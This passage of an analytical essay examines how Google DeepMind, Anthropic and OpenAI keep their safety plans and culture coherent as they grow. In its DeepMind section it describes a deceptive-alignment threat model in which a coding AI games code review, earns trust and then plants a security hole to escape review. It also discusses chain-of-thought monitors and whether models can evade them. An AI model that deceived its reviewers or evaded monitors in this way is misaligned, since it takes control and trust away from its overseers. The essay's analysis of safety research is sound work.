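| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm its developers didn't intend | It gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Yes |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing it | It overloads a power line that needed maintenance | No, because ordinary safety engineering should prevent most severe cases |
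| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or AI systems interact badly, with no single one at fault | AI companions draw people away from real relationships | No, because these often need new norms or institutions |

The areas group risks by the kind of defense they need, which can surprise newcomers because other researchers often treat "loss of control" as one topic. Shah and colleagues divide it among three areas because stopping a person who deliberately sets an AI loose has more in common with stopping a terrorist than with fixing a badly trained model.

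The team also defines what it means for an AI to "know" something. Suppose a chatbot jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. The team calls this a mistake, because the harm couldn't have been predicted from the model or its training. If the cause of the harm was present in the model or its training, they call it misalignment, even if the model couldn't put the cause into words. Without a shared definition, two colleagues could agree on everything a model did and still argue about whether it was misaligned.

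The choice of research depends on five assumptions about how AI will develop.

| Assumption | What the team concludes from it |
|---|---|
| AI will keep improving through the current approach, based on learning, search and more computing power | Work on safety methods that fit the way companies train models now |
| AI abilities won't stop at the human level | Use AI to help people supervise AI, since people alone will miss things |
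| Nobody knows when very powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible | Prefer measures that a company could put in place at short notice |
| AI that does AI research could make progress much faster | Be ready to hand some safety research to AI as well |
| Abilities won't jump suddenly unless computing power or research effort does | Test methods as models improve, and leave the most distant dangers for later |

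A new hire can use a table like this to see why the team turned down a proposal, such as one to spend ten years on a mathematical theory of agents. Shah and colleagues think research of that kind deserves funding, but they leave it out of their own plan because it might not be ready in time. A colleague who expected powerful AI in 2050 could reasonably decide to include it.

The team also explains what would happen if the first assumption were wrong. If progress stalled, much of its research would matter less, but there would also be less danger. If a different way of building AI replaced the current one, the team would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach.

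### From a threat model to a project

Shah and colleagues are most concerned about a threat model called *deceptive alignment*. It goes further than the threat model in the team's short course because the AI system also knows that its developers don't want its long-term goal, and it deliberately takes power away from people to achieve it.

Their example is a system that writes software. Programmers review its code, and its training rewards it for every change that goes into use. It learns to pursue accepted changes rather than good code, and it takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it, they give it more permissions and watch it less. It then adds a security hole that later lets it release code without review.

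This requires a flawed reward, a long-term goal that the system picks up from it, and the ability to plan. Shah and colleagues consider flawed rewards very common and expect models to become able to plan as they improve. They are least sure about the long-term goal, which they rate anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. A newcomer who finds the story far-fetched can see which part Shah and colleagues also doubt.

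The team's work on monitoring follows from this threat model in a few steps:

1. AI may come to exceed human abilities, so reviewers could miss a subtle fault and training could reward it. The team therefore wants a second line of defense that works even if the model is misaligned.
2. A model that deceives its reviewers for long has to plan, and planning of this kind is difficult.
3. Current models do much of their difficult reasoning in writing, in a text called the *chain of thought*. If a task is too hard to do without this text, a monitor that reads it has a chance of seeing the plan.
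4. The team therefore tested whether models could evade such a monitor when they needed to reason in writing, and found that they struggled. It also built tests of how stealthy models are and how well they understand their own situation. With Google's security teams, it then added monitors to AI agents that the company uses internally.

Someone assigned to the stealth tests can use these steps to work out what would make the tests obsolete. If models learn to do hard reasoning without writing it down, step 3 fails, but the danger in the first two steps remains. In Farquhar and Shah (2026), *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, the team says it will focus more on situations where nobody can monitor a model through its written reasoning.

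### What the authors learned by writing it

In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, soon after the plan's publication, Filan asked Albanie, a co-author, what the point of it was, since most of it would be familiar to people in AI safety. Albanie, who had worked mainly on the plan's assumptions, said the team wanted to explain its choices and expose them to criticism, including from inside the company.

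Writing the plan also made him examine the team's unstated assumptions and ask what evidence supported each one and when the team should give it up. He had heard people say loosely that AI progress is smooth, and had seen research built on that idea, but now he had to work through the arguments. He came away more concerned about very rapid progress and moved more of his research toward it, for example by learning how to protect a model from theft. The plan may therefore have first affected shared context among people who were already on the team.

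The interview also shows how a reader can misunderstand a written plan. Filan, who interviews AI safety researchers for a podcast, said he had at first misunderstood the assumption about sudden jumps. It concerns jumps relative to computing power and research effort, not calendar time. If AI systems did most of the research, abilities could rise smoothly by that measure and still change completely within weeks. Filan then asked how people could test and fix anything at that speed. Albanie replied that AI would have to do much of the safety work, and that development would have to stop if the checks couldn't keep up.

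Filan was also puzzled that Shah and colleagues say their approach isn't primarily aimed at automating safety research, when it seemed to depend on doing so. Albanie explained that automation would become central only if progress accelerated. An experienced reader needed an author's help with both points, so many new hires will too, but they can ask the authors in person.

The plan doesn't assign anybody a project. In early 2025 Shah wrote that most members chose their own, as long as they could convince him that the work would plausibly reduce risk and could find enough collaborators. He guessed that his own views drove about half of the team's priorities, but called this number completely made up. Albanie likewise said that differences in research taste help set the team's direction. The plan is therefore mostly useful to newcomers as a guide to what a convincing argument looks like, though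 they can't learn from it which arguments Shah tends to find weak.

### Which priorities moved

The team publishes a summary of its research every year or two. Much of the work changed between the August 2024 and July 2026 updates.

| Area | August 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of Gemini, Google's current AI model | Mostly left to other teams | A new area, called deep alignment, works closely with the Gemini teams |
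| Monitoring | Planned, but not one of the main bets | In use on AI agents inside Google |
| Interpretability | Mainly sparse autoencoders | Detectors for misuse, and investigations of suspicious behavior |
| Frontier safety | A small team led it for all of Google | Spread across many teams |
| Debate, in which AI systems criticize each other's answers before a judge | Theory, and experiments with no new training | Mainly experiments, still unpublished |

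The first row describes a near reversal in the team's approach. Shah and Farquhar write that the team used to avoid Gemini's day-to-day priorities because working on them took a lot of effort and they seemed like poor analogies for future risks. They now think current models are probably similar enough to the models that will speed up AI research that progress on the former will carry over to the latter. Early choices may also have lasting effects on later models. And if progress is very fast, a Gemini model from the near future may do that research itself, so its alignment matters directly.

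The team member who guessed in 2024 that a focus on present-day safety would slow research tenfold didn't want such work to be the main thing "at least while models are still not that capable". Models have since become much more capable, so the team's change of policy is consistent with what he wrote then. A newcomer who knew only the old policy might instead conclude that the team had given in to commercial pressure. The public record doesn't rule that out, but it offers another explanation that a skeptical colleague can check.

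Farquhar and Shah write that the outline of the overall plan has hardly changed. One explanation is that the structure was right and only the details needed revising. Another is that the plan covers so many kinds of research that almost any change of direction would fit within it. For example, the plan included interpretability as a way to strengthen other defenses, and it could stay there after the team moved most of its effort away from its main interpretability method. A plan this broad is useful for explaining why a topic matters, but less useful for deciding how many people should work on it.

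Specific goals are easier to check. In early 2025 Shah listed six things he hoped the team would do by the end of the year, and guessed that it would manage four or five. One was to publish the plan, which it did. Another was to show that some form of debate beats strong alternatives on a realistic task, but the team had published no such result by July 2026. The summary from that month doesn't go through the list, so a new member would have to work out how many of the goals the team met.

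### What the team asks of recruits

In 2025 the team told applicants that they didn't need to have read hundreds of alignment papers. It wanted people who understood the basic reasons for the work and could think about AI systems nobody had built yet. An interviewer might ask whether a certain kind of AI would interfere with its own training if it learned how the training worked. The question has no correct answer, and candidates could ask what the terms meant, so it comes closer to testing research judgment than a quiz on the literature would.

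The 2026 post puts more weight on agreement. Farquhar and Shah look for mission alignment, initiative and teamwork in applicants. By mission alignment they mean accepting that AGI might come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that the team has a responsibility to do something about it. They find this hard to judge from a résumé, so they ask applicants to explain in a paragraph, preferably bluntly, why they want the job.

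Members of Google DeepMind's safety team describe how they think their team differs from those at Anthropic and OpenAI. They say it prefers producing evidence to advocacy, concentrates on more capable future systems, and tries to make its projects serve one overall approach. They say they list these traits to attract people who like them. They also acknowledge that the focus on future systems probably made the team late to some useful work on present ones.

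Selecting people this way takes little effort, since some who dislike the approach will never apply. But like Anthropic's culture interview, it may also keep useful dissenters away. Farquhar and Shah say that members still disagree significantly about the details and the best plan, and that the team will listen to anyone who raises an objection, though both help lead the team and gave these assurances in a recruiting post.

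### How Anthropic publishes its plans

Anthropic described its general thinking in a 2023 statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*. Shah and colleagues consider it the closest thing to their own plan, though they put much more emphasis on monitoring, security and training that holds up in new situations. They also cite Anthropic for the idea that nobody knows how hard alignment will be. Today's training methods might be largely enough, or it might be impossible to supervise a system with superhuman abilities. In 2025 Anthropic added a list of recommended research directions, which aren't necessarily the ones its own researchers are pursuing.

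Anthropic now also publishes safety goals with deadlines and moves the old ones to an archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. One goal, from February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding ways around the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays for finding such weaknesses. The company gave itself until January 1, 2027, and said it was moderately confident of success. It reported that it had finished on October 6, 2026, after comparing its automated system with several months of outside submissions.

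A new employee can learn from Anthropic's record what the company promised, how sure it was, and what it counted as success. Google DeepMind's team explains its reasons at greater length but does not publish comparable scores. But Anthropic judged its own result, and a company that publishes its scores has a reason to choose goals it expects to meet.

Anthropic's clearest public change of direction came on December 3, 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the company's interpretability researchers had mainly been trying to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. They now concentrate on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

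Lindsey gives reasons that a newcomer could check. Claude models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real people and systems. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text will miss more. Step 3 of the DeepMind team's argument is weak for the same reason, and both teams respond partly by looking inside the model.

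Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Posts like these may especially help people who join after a change. These newcomers will find years of papers about the old method, and without an explanation they might spend months on an approach their colleagues have abandoned.

### Old, edited and unanimous

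The DeepMind researchers and Lindsey each announced a shift that had already taken place over the preceding year. Someone who prepared for a job at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 by reading the team's older statements would have studied priorities the team was already moving away from. People inside a company can hear about such a change at lunch, but outsiders rely more on published plans, so the delay probably affects them most.

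Parts of the DeepMind plan are also out of date. In April 2025 the team wrote that interpretability had not yet produced the safety applications they hoped for. By July 2026 the team had helped put detectors that read Gemini's internal activity into Google's defenses against misuse.

Publication also changes what people write. Shah and Farquhar say that most of the team's work on protective measures for Google's models is unpublished. The team also said it had to consult many people across Google before publishing the Frontier Safety Framework. A plan that has to satisfy so many readers is unlikely to include, for example, a frank account of which executives are skeptical. New staff presumably have access to internal versions, but we can't tell how much these differ from the published ones.

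In November 2025, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic posted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* under the name evhub. It is a public adaptation of a document he had written for colleagues about a month earlier, and he thanks 19 people for comments and discussion. The public version is still candid about his worries, so adapting a document for the public needn't make it bland, but readers can't see what he left out.

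A plan with thirty authors may also suggest more agreement than there is. Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that researchers Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels resigned from Google DeepMind in September 2026 after raising concerns about safety and the pace of AI development. Engels had been on the AGI safety team and warned of "immense harm" within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026). Neither was an author of the 2025 plan, but both had helped write the interpretability announcement.

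Their warnings don't contradict the plan's threat models. Shah and colleagues also think powerful AI could arrive by 2030 and could cause severe harm. The disagreement may be over whether one of the plan's conditions holds. The plan leaves the most distant dangers for later, as long as safety research speeds up along with AI. Chughtai warned that AI progress may be outpacing alignment research. If it is, the condition isn't being met and, by its own reasoning, the plan should change. But the plan doesn't address competition between companies, so a researcher who wanted the whole industry to slow down would find little in it to dispute.

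## Memos and company-wide talks at Anthropic

Leaders can tell their own staff things they would leave out of a published plan. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei does much of this himself, speaking to the whole company every two weeks and writing to employees on Slack between talks.

The fullest description comes from an interview Amodei gave the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He estimated that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on Anthropic's culture. As the company grew, he found it harder to take part directly in training models and building products, and he thought keeping people working together was a better use of his time. He put the staff at 2,500. By the end of September it was about 5,300, so more than half of the September staff had probably joined after the interview.

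### The Dario Vision Quest

The talk is called Dario Vision Quest, or DVQ. Amodei tried to resist the name because it made him sound as if he were going off to smoke peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus. He brings a document of three or four pages and speaks for about an hour on three or four topics, such as Anthropic's models and products, the rest of the industry, and geopolitics. He tells employees what he and the other leaders are thinking, then answers questions. He says a large fraction of the company attends, in person or online.

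凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, adds war and the future of society to the list of topics. One employee said Amodei is always thinking about the singularity, a point at which AI progress becomes extremely fast. Amodei has had the company's economists model how it would affect US output and unemployment.

Amodei uses Slack to answer employees' questions and to comment on things he sees at the company. He also writes about concerns that come up in Anthropic's staff surveys. He told Patel he wants a reputation for telling the company the truth and acknowledging problems, without the defensive language that companies often use in public.

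The usual alternative is to pass messages down through managers, which Amodei said could mean six levels. If each level preserved 90% of a message, only 53% would reach the bottom. A talk avoids this loss. It also lets the audience know that their colleagues have heard the same thing, which Weber suspected was important in his experiment on growing groups. People who read a Slack post alone can be less sure of this.

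The talks can account for only a small part of the time Amodei spends on culture. A third to 40% of two 50-hour weeks is 33 to 40 hours, and the talk takes one hour plus preparation. He also credited careful hiring, the other founders, and his sister Daniela, who runs the company day to day. Even if Anthropic's culture is in good shape, we can't tell how much the talks contributed.

### The 2022 memo and the public essays

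In a 2022 memo, when Anthropic had fewer than a hundred employees, Amodei wrote that he saw a 20 to 30 percent chance of AGI causing "the destruction or permanent stunting of humanity", and that truly capable AI seemed more powerful and dangerous than nuclear weapons. The memo became public through court records, and The Washington Post quoted it in the November 2026 article that Slashdot excerpted.

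Everyone learns from a memo like this how high the chief executive thinks the stakes are. An employee who put the risk at 2% would know they disagreed with him by a factor of ten or more, and could ask why. But a probability doesn't specify a threat model, so two researchers could both accept 25% and still disagree about which danger to study.

Amodei's message seems to have changed little since then. 凤凰网 reports that he later put the chance of AI turning out very badly at 25%, and Nolan notes that the company's 2026 prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is good evidence that the official view persisted as the company grew, but much weaker evidence of what employees believe.

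Amodei told Patel that he wouldn't describe his internal writing as essays. His long essays are public, and the Washington Post counts them among the ways he leads his staff. He wrote one over the winter break that runs 38 pages, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In it, he describes the arrival of powerful AI as a "rite of passage" that will test humanity. In a policy essay from June 2026, Amodei argued that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act. A new hire can read both essays before their first day and understand why Anthropic's leaders want governments to prepare early.

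### A bigger audience

The more people Amodei speaks to, the less chance each of them has to respond. Suppose he takes ten questions after each talk, or 260 a year. Suppose also that each employee has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking any given memo to the press.

| Employees | Average time between questions for one person | Chance that at least one person leaks the memo |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 weeks | 4% |
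| 300 | 14 months | 26% |
| 2,500 | Nearly 10 years | 92% |
| 5,300 | 20 years | 99.5% |

In early 2026, Amodei sent Anthropic's staff a memo about the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and the memo leaked to The Information. *Anthropic CEO’s Candid Comments Imperil Chances of a Compromise* (Peers) called it "no-holds-barred". According to *In Anthropic Feuds, the Personal Collides With the Political* (Wingfield, Woo and colleagues), the memo derailed talks with the Pentagon and needled OpenAI.

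Semafor argued that the memo was unnecessary, since it was bound to leak and employees already knew Amodei's position from his public protest. Employees did know where he stood, but they may have learned more from the memo about his reasons, including ones he wouldn't have given in public. However, a leader who expects every memo to leak will start writing for outsiders, and then employees will learn nothing extra. Amodei seems to have kept writing memos, since the Washington Post was still describing long ones on Slack in November.

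A leader's frankness doesn't guarantee that employees will be candid. In *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) compares Amodei's style to the "radical transparency" of the investor Ray Dalio, who encourages employees to criticize even senior colleagues. Some critics say Dalio's method can make people more guarded. An employee who doubts the company's strategy might hesitate to say so in front of thousands of colleagues. The staff surveys may be a better way for Amodei to hear such doubts, especially if the answers are anonymous.

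### Learning the reasons without the judgment

Talks and memos work well for sharing facts that everyone needs and the reasons for major decisions. Someone who knows why the company limited access to a model can make a sensible guess about a case that no policy covers. Amodei made a similar argument to Patel about training Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He said a model behaves more consistently when it learns principles than when it gets a list of rules, because rules are hard to generalize from.

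However, some decisions never get a proper explanation. Amodei worries that he may make a critical choice when someone walks into his office with half a page of text and gives him two minutes to pick A or B. He might make thirty other decisions that day without knowing which will matter. He could describe such a choice at the next talk, but he might have to reconstruct his reasons or might not think to mention it.

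Newcomers also hear mostly the current reasons. If median tenure at Anthropic is about eight months, half the staff could have attended at most about 17 talks. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research that makes AI more capable, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing toward AI that improves itself as desirable. Someone who joined recently may have heard a good case for the last position without learning what persuaded the company to give up the first two. Employees could trace the change if they had the documents from the old talks, but it isn't clear whether new hires receive them.

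Research judgment is much harder to pass on through memos and talks. A researcher can learn from a talk that the interpretability team now favors work that becomes useful within 18 months, but not how to tell in week three that an experiment will fail. Seeing colleagues' unfinished work would help more with that. For example, if someone posts a disappointing result and a senior colleague replies that the comparison group is wrong, every newcomer who reads the exchange learns something about the team's standards.

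There seems to be no detailed first-hand account of how Anthropic's researchers share work in progress. The best example is a 2025 document on alignment by Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher, who circulated it inside the company before publishing it. However, the document was an argument about the whole field rather than a report of early results.

Some of the silence is probably due to security. Vendrov recalls an all-hands meeting at which an FBI agent told employees that foreign intelligence agencies were probably already targeting them. He signed confidentiality agreements, and he describes today's Anthropic as having "many silos and secrets". According to 凤凰网, Amodei had earlier made much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels private at OpenAI. If Anthropic's safety teams keep results from each other for similar reasons, a newcomer may know more about Amodei's views on geopolitics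 than about another team's failed experiments, but we don't know how often this happens.

### Agreement under pressure

Vendrov was one of about forty employees at Anthropic, and within two months he could explain why the company was automating customer support. The revenue would help it raise money, which would pay for bigger models and more research. He found the leaders very responsive to criticism, but he still felt the company wasn't doing what mattered. He writes that he "can't win any of the arguments". He decided he needed better arguments and stronger evidence, and he kept working.

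A leader giving a talk would have trouble noticing this. Vendrov knew the reasons and had stopped objecting, so he would have looked like someone who agreed. His doubts may have been wrong, and a person who keeps losing arguments should consider that possibility. But if many employees react as he did, leaders will overestimate how much agreement there is, and the error will be larger for leaders who are better at arguing.

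Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to research training models to use computers, later led a research infrastructure team, and resigned around August 2026. Zarkesh argues in the letter that people who trust Anthropic more than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Zarkesh thinks the company then has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, because a kinder view would weaken the case for racing them. Zarkesh recognized the extent of this "motivated reasoning" only after leaving, and writes that biases are hard to see among intelligent, well-meaning people who share them.

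More talks wouldn't solve this problem and could make it worse if the speaker has the same bias. In March's simulation, an organization learned best when members adopted its official beliefs slowly and those beliefs changed quickly in response to better-informed members. A persuasive chief executive who speaks every two weeks probably makes members adopt the official beliefs faster. Whether he also makes those beliefs change faster depends on what he does with the questions and surveys.

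Zarkesh's account is unusually useful because it is signed and specific, and Zarkesh credits Anthropic with costly decisions such as delaying the training of its next frontier model. But Zarkesh wrote it after three months of conversations with people outside the company, including competitors' employees, who may be biased about Anthropic.

### What Fortune and the Washington Post found

Two news reports from November 2026 on Anthropic's culture seem at first to conflict. Nolan reported in Fortune that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. The Washington Post, as excerpted by Slashdot, described a tight-knit company where Amodei's output has established beliefs "treated as obvious, urgent and righteous". The beliefs it listed were that AI will inevitably surpass people, that the US has to hold back China's progress in AI, and that Claude may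 be conscious.

Both reports could be accurate. Employees may share a general picture of the future, which Amodei describes to them every two weeks, and still disagree about how much money or speed to give up for safety. None of the Post's three beliefs would settle that question. The first could even weaken the case for delay, since someone who thinks superhuman AI is inevitable may see little point in one company holding back.

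Nolan's sources were three former employees and two people familiar with the company. The Post interviewed more than twelve people who know the company's culture, several of them current or former employees. At least some of those interviewed asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation from Anthropic. That fear is some evidence about candor, though people who leave any large company may have similar concerns.

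Anonymous accounts like these can show that some insiders hold a view, particularly when several people give it independently, but not how common the view is. At a departure rate of 0.11, about 480 people would have left Anthropic between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If one in twenty of them thought the safety culture had weakened, that would be 24 people, and a reporter would need to find only three. The Post's phrase "treated as obvious" is also a problem because it is the reporters' summary. A belief can look obvious to outsiders because nobody questions it, or because people argued about it thoroughly years ago.

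Anthropic's spokesperson answered Nolan by restating the company's aim of making AI developers compete on safety. "We remain true to our vision," the spokesperson said. In the statement, the spokesperson didn't address whether the culture was hard to maintain.

Amodei told Patel in February that the leaders had done "an extraordinarily good job, even if not perfect" of holding the company together. He thought some competitors were losing coherence as they grew. He also acknowledged the commercial pressure in that interview, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). On the day the company went public, he promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe. Critics will compare that promise with the pledge on training that Anthropic dropped earlier in the year.

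The staff surveys could be better evidence than any of these statements, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the results on culture. It would be especially informative to ask people who joined in different years what they would want the company to do if a safety test failed a week before a launch.

### The company and its safety teams

Nearly all this evidence concerns the whole company. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, so its original culture was largely that of safety researchers. As it hired salespeople and product engineers, the average employee would have become less focused on safety even if the safety teams hadn't changed.

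Nolan's sources could be right about Anthropic as a whole without telling us anything about its safety researchers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that at the end of 2024 Anthropic had 140 safety staff, all mainly worried about catastrophic risk, and 800 other employees, half of whom felt the same. That makes 57% of the company. Suppose it now has 500 safety staff, all still worried, and 4,800 other employees, a third of whom are. The share across the company has fallen to 40%, while the share on the safety teams is still 100%.

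Zarkesh reports that Anthropic recently moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities work to safety. They may have heard dozens of Amodei's talks and know the company well, but some will never have designed a test for deception or argued about which threat model to prioritize. The talks give them a head start on understanding why the company cares about safety. They would still have to learn from their new colleagues how to do the research.

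## OpenAI: safety teams in a company that doubled each year

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic as a safety group and added a business later. By contrast, about 30 of OpenAI's roughly 800 staff worked on the safety of future AGI systems at the start of 2024. They depended on a growing number of colleagues, most of whom didn't share their background.

### Leo Gao's account

The most useful description of the result comes from a comment by Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, on the forum post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*. The post lists ways a company could take risks that nearly all its employees would oppose. For example, it could hire people who think the risk is small, get rid of those who object, or keep the worrying facts in separate teams. Gao gave his impression of which of these applied.

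Gao called selective hiring "very real", but said applicants do much of the selecting themselves. By his account, many people who worry about existential risk refuse to join OpenAI, and those who join and care a lot often leave, largely because they become very stressed. He guessed that the vast majority of the staff don't take existential risk from AGI seriously, and that a majority probably don't take AGI itself seriously either.

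He thought deliberate secrecy between teams explained little of this. In a big company, teams stop talking unless somebody keeps them talking, and even teams that talk seldom change course unless management pushes them to. He knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on beliefs about existential risk, Leopold Aschenbrenner, and he considered that case complicated. Most of the people worried about existential risk who left had felt sidelined or unhappy.

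According to Gao, it takes constant effort to maintain a culture in any company of more than ten people. OpenAI had roughly doubled every year he had been there, and he thought growth that fast made it inevitable that "your culture will splinter". People from Google and Amazon bring those companies' habits and group together with others from the same company, forming what he called "googletowns and amazontowns".

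This harms a shared culture more than ordinary dilution does. A newcomer who arrives alone has to learn how the new colleagues work, but a Google engineer who joins a team of former Google engineers can keep working as before, and will feel pressure from them to do so.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked on OpenAI's coding product, saw something similar from outside the safety teams. He wrote in 2025 that the company grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in the year after he arrived, which is faster than Gao's average. He found code by Google veterans next to rough notebooks by new PhDs, and about half a dozen software libraries that did the same job.

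French-Owen also thought that more people worked on safety than online critics supposed. Most of the work he saw dealt with practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with bioweapons, and less with AI systems that seek power. He spent only about a year at OpenAI and called it very secretive, so he could have missed much of the work. But his account suggests that an engineer could know OpenAI did a lot of safety work and rarely come across the threat model that had brought many of the safety researchers there.

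### Self-selection, sidelining and departure

According to Gao, worried people decline to apply, and those who do join find it hard to get support for the work they came to do. OpenAI gives promotions and resources for work that is obviously useful to the company, and Gao writes that an alignment project "gets a huge boost" if it might improve a model's abilities or prevent an embarrassing failure in the current product. A researcher who wants to know whether some future model could hide its aims might therefore propose a study of why today's chatbot misleads its users. Gao thinks this is probably why so much research described as alignment is about aligning GPT-5 rather than AGI.

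He doesn't attribute this to hostility toward safety, because abstract research on making models more capable has the same trouble, and he thinks a company that ignored usefulness would fail. Still, the third step follows, and some of the people who care most leave. Their departures presumably discourage other worried people from applying.

A short calculation shows how these steps compare. Suppose a share *q* of new hires are worried about existential risk and the company grows at a rate *r*. Worried employees leave at a rate *d*₁ and everyone else at a rate *d*₀. The worried share of the staff stops changing when the company hires just enough worried people to replace those who leave and keep up with growth. That happens at

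*q*(*r* + *d*₀) / (*r* + *d*₁ − *q*(*d*₁ − *d*₀))

The table uses 0.20 for *d*₀, roughly the departure rate implied by OpenAI's two-year retention. The other inputs are invented.

| Company | Worried share of hires | Departure rate of worried staff | Worried share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles yearly | 20% | 0.20 | 20% |
| Doubles yearly | 20% | 0.60 | 15% |
| Doubles yearly | 10% | 0.20 | 10% |
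| Doesn't grow | 20% | 0.60 | 8% |

In a company that doubles every year, the share of worried staff depends more on who applies than on who leaves. Tripling the rate at which worried staff leave lowers their share from 20% to 15%, while halving their share among new hires lowers it to 10%. But departures damage shared context more than these figures show, because they remove the long-serving people who could tell newcomers what the group had already tried. At the higher departure rate, the proportion of worried staff who have been at the company for more than two years falls from 17% to 8%.

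One reader of Gao's comments found it "insane" that the heads of AI companies warn of human extinction while most of their staff don't take the warning seriously, and asked whether there was a taboo on discussing it. Gao replied that this was "pretty normal". He doubted that the average Amazon employee has strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. In his view, most people see their job as just a job and have families and houses to think about, so even without a taboo they wouldn't settle deep disagreements with their coworkers.

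Another commenter objected that this hadn't always been normal at OpenAI. Gao himself had said that people with strong views on safety stay away or leave, and the commenter thought the obvious reading was that the company had "actively filtered against" them.

Few people at the company would hold strong views under either explanation, so Gao's impression of the average employee can't distinguish between them. The number of worried people would be better evidence than their share, because hiring can turn a large minority into a tiny one without anybody leaving. If the number falls while the company is growing, something besides growth is reducing it. Even then, "actively" may be too strong, since a company can lose these people through its ordinary promotion rules without anyone intending it.

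### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to keep AI systems much smarter than people under control. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI also pledged 20% of its computing power to the team. The pledge mattered because alignment researchers test their methods by training and running models, so they compete with product teams for the same machines. In an interview that thezvi summarized in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said the pledge had been a key part of recruiting many people and that OpenAI broke it.

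*OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) describes the 20% as a pledge to the team. OpenAI later wrote that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the whole company over several years, and that it was keeping the commitment. It also said the pledge applied to computing resources it "had secured" by July 2023. If OpenAI's total computing resources doubled every year after that, the pledged amount would have been only 5% of the total two years later.

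According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker report, the team received only about 1% to 2%. That figure doesn't refute OpenAI's version, which also counts other teams. Either way, people who had joined because of a well-publicized promise found that their employer interpreted it differently than they did, and they would have had reason to doubt the next promise.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power, and that safety culture had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

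Salib treats the resignations as strong evidence because OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on the problem, and both men could have had prestigious jobs making models more capable. He concludes that either OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously or the people leaving were delusional. But researchers may also leave to continue the same work at a rival, or because they have fallen out with their bosses. Sutskever, unlike Leike, said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI.

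By August 2024, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were left, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher interviewed for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). At the company's usual departure rate, about four of the thirty would have left in eight months, not about fourteen, and growth can't account for the difference. Kokotajlo had resigned in April, so he was partly counting from outside, and the total depends on who counts as working on AGI safety. But Goldman names ten people who left, not including Kokotajlo, and even ten would be more than twice the expected number.

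Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned toward products, though he couldn't speak for all of them. Some who stayed had moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects. He also described a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what researchers could publish. OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate about risk crucial.

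He also said that the views a company considers reasonable depend on what the majority thinks and on the incentives people face. As the majority changes, a researcher's ordinary opinion can therefore become an eccentric one without the researcher changing their mind.

### The exit agreements

People who left OpenAI in this period also had a financial reason not to explain why. The company's exit papers included a promise not to criticize it, and departing employees weren't allowed to disclose that promise. Anyone who broke the promise could lose their equity, including shares they had already earned.

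After this became public in May 2024, Altman confirmed that the papers had contained a provision about canceling equity. He said that OpenAI had never used it, that he hadn't known about it and should have, and that the company was already fixing the paperwork. OpenAI then told current and former employees that it wouldn't cancel vested equity, whatever they had signed. A commentary in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* points out that OpenAI could truthfully say it had never taken anyone's equity and still have threatened to do so, and the threat would have kept people quiet.

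In Weber's experiment, newcomers maintained a group's standards only when they could see how the group had behaved. A new safety researcher at OpenAI in early 2024 would have learned a lot from a frank account of why the last few safety researchers had left, but the exit terms discouraged anyone from giving one. Those terms also make the friendly farewell messages of that period hard to interpret, because someone who stood to lose a lot of money by complaining might well have chosen to be polite.

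### Seven people to explain the mission

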